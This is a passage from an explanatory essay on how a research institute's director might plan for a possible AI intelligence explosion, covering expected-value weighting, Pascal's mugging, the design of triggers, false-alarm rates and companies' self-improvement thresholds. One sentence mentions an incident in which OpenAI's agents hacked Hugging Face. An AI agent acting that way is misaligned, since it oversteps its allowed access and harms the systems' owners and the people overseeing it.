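All three approaches favour better information about what AI companies are doing, so governments can collect it without first agreeing on how likely an explosion is. The approaches conflict over who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support the release of open models, which anyone can download, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course, which is difficult with open models because a company cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.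 Concentrating AI in a few companies could be just as hard to reverse, since those companies might use their power to keep control.

### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

Some people who work on AI safety argue that planners should give an early explosion more weight than its probability alone would justify, because few others are preparing for it and each action would achieve more. One reason to believe this, which MacAskill and Moorhouse give, is that machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by choosing where to work but will lose most of that influence once AI automates their research.

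The argument is sound if the difference in impact is real. Suppose a month of the institute's research would do five times as much good if an explosion began by the end of 2029. At a 10% probability, those futures account for 0.5 out of 1.4 units of expected benefit (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or 36%. The director could then reasonably spend much more than a tenth of the research budget on preparing for them. The 36% applies only to the research's expected benefit. The probability of an explosion is still 10%, so she shouldn't use the 36% to decide on the credit line.

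The extra weight also applies only to work that will be finished in time. A two-year project that starts in January 2027 will not be ready for an explosion that begins in 2027 or 2028. Excluding those futures leaves a 6% chance of an explosion that the project is ready for, and the share of the expected benefit that comes from an explosion falls from 36% to 25%. A small institute might also have less influence during an explosion, if overwhelmed governments stopped reading its reports. If its work did only a fifth as much good as usual during an explosion, futures with an explosion would account for about 2% of the benefit. She needs a specific reason, beyond a shortage of time, to expect more influence.

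### When the loss is enormous

If B is large enough, the threshold rule can justify almost anything. Someone could tell the director that a $20,000 donation might prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The threshold would then be one in five billion, and it is hard to be sure that any probability is lower than that. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by promising an astronomical reward. Narayanan and Kapoor note that cost-benefit analysis tends to produce absurd conclusions when people treat a loss as infinite.

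This is a reason to check how a calculation works, but it doesn't discredit precautions against a 10% risk. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. In the donation example, the relevant probability is the chance that this $20,000 prevents the catastrophe, which could be billions of times smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. The donation might also make matters worse, for example by helping a careless company. If nobody can say which effect is more likely, multiplying by $100 trillion doesn't help anyone decide whether to donate.

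The credit line is easier to justify because the director can explain how it would save money, and at 10% it would still break even if it saved $200,000 instead of $300,000. For more speculative projects, she could set aside a fixed share of the budget, such as 5%. That limit is arbitrary and will sometimes rule out a good project, but it prevents one enormous guess from determining the whole plan.

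### What a trigger needs

The director has to choose her triggers before the evidence arrives, because both optimists and sceptics can easily explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. For each trigger, she writes down what she will measure, what reading will count, who can observe it, how often it will give a false alarm and what she will do in response.

A threshold needs more than a clear definition before it can trigger action. Clymer and colleagues define one threshold as the point at which an AI company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers, but they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing that an intelligence explosion has begun once AI does 50% of machine-learning researchers' work, so that people do not get used to each small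 step and miss the overall change. For the director to use this as a trigger, someone would have to measure that share consistently, and she would have to decide what to do at 50%.

CSET distinguishes indicators that give early warning from those that lag. Benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, but they can give early warning because AI usually acquires an ability before companies use it widely. Figures on how companies use AI are more realistic but arrive later. Staff numbers may change later still, since a company could stop relying on its researchers long before it dismissed them.

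False alarms matter because the director thinks an explosion by the end of 2029 is unlikely, with a probability of 10%. Her estimates for the month-long research test imply a 60% chance that AI will pass it by the end of 2027 if such an explosion is coming, and a 16% chance if not. A pass would therefore raise her probability only to 30%, so 70% of such alarms would be false. It would justify expanding the staged plan but not the full reorganisation, which needs a probability of 49%.

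Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. At its steady pace, the ECI record rises about 7.5 points in half a year. With a standard deviation of 3 points around that rise, a 12-point trigger has a 7% chance of a false alarm in any half-year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in six half-years is 34%. Raising the trigger to 13.5 points reduces this to 13%, but also reduces the chance of catching a doubled pace in any half-year from 84% to 69%.

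### Borrowing a company's threshold

AI companies' own thresholds could serve as triggers, but a company may announce that it has met one too late to give the director new evidence. Anthropic has a threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress, and it announced that it had met the threshold weeks after METR's estimate. The director has already taken that estimate into account, so the announcement gives her no reason to raise her probability again.

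A doubling is a weak trigger because it could occur with either an explosion or a lasting bottleneck, so she sets her next trigger at four times the old pace, as estimated by an independent assessor. The top of METR's range for October was three times the old pace, so ordinary measurement error is unlikely to set off the new trigger.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

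The "High" threshold is difficult for outsiders to check. The fivefold pace is more precise, but it would come too late for most of the director's plans. Three months spent confirming that pace would see as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate, and the event she is preparing for might already have begun. Companies can also revise their policies, so she keeps a dated copy of any wording she relies on.

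All such thresholds depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic chose to publish the internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, and it could stop. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators companies must report. The European duty to report incidents also has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that under a narrow reading of the law, incidents similar to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could go unreported.

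The director therefore can't treat missing information as reassuring. She adds a trigger for it, but keeps the response inexpensive because companies often have ordinary reasons not to publish. She also adds a trigger for spending less, because the staged plan isn't worth its cost below about 5.5%.

| What she watches for | Who can observe it | False alarms | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ECI record rises at least 13.5 points in half a year | Anyone, from public scores | About 13% over three years | Check the cause with two outside experts and make no new commitments longer than a year until they reply |
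| AI outperforms people on month-long research projects by the end of 2027 | Independent evaluators | 16% if no explosion is coming | Raise the probability to 30%, start the specialised training and enlarge the credit line |
| An independent assessor finds that a leading company has reached four times its old pace | The company and assessors it admits | Unknown, since no company has reached this pace before | Review the whole plan within two weeks |
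| A company says that AI now does all of its AI research | The company | Probably few, but the warning may come too late | Use the emergency plan for a sudden loss of income |
| Leading companies publish no new figures for six months, and no outside assessor does either | Anyone | Frequent | Ask contacts at the companies and METR, but spend nothing yet |
| AI has not passed the month-long research test by the end of 2027 | Independent evaluators | Not an alarm: a 40% chance even if an explosion is coming | Lower the probability to 5% and let the credit line lapse, but keep the break clause and staff training |
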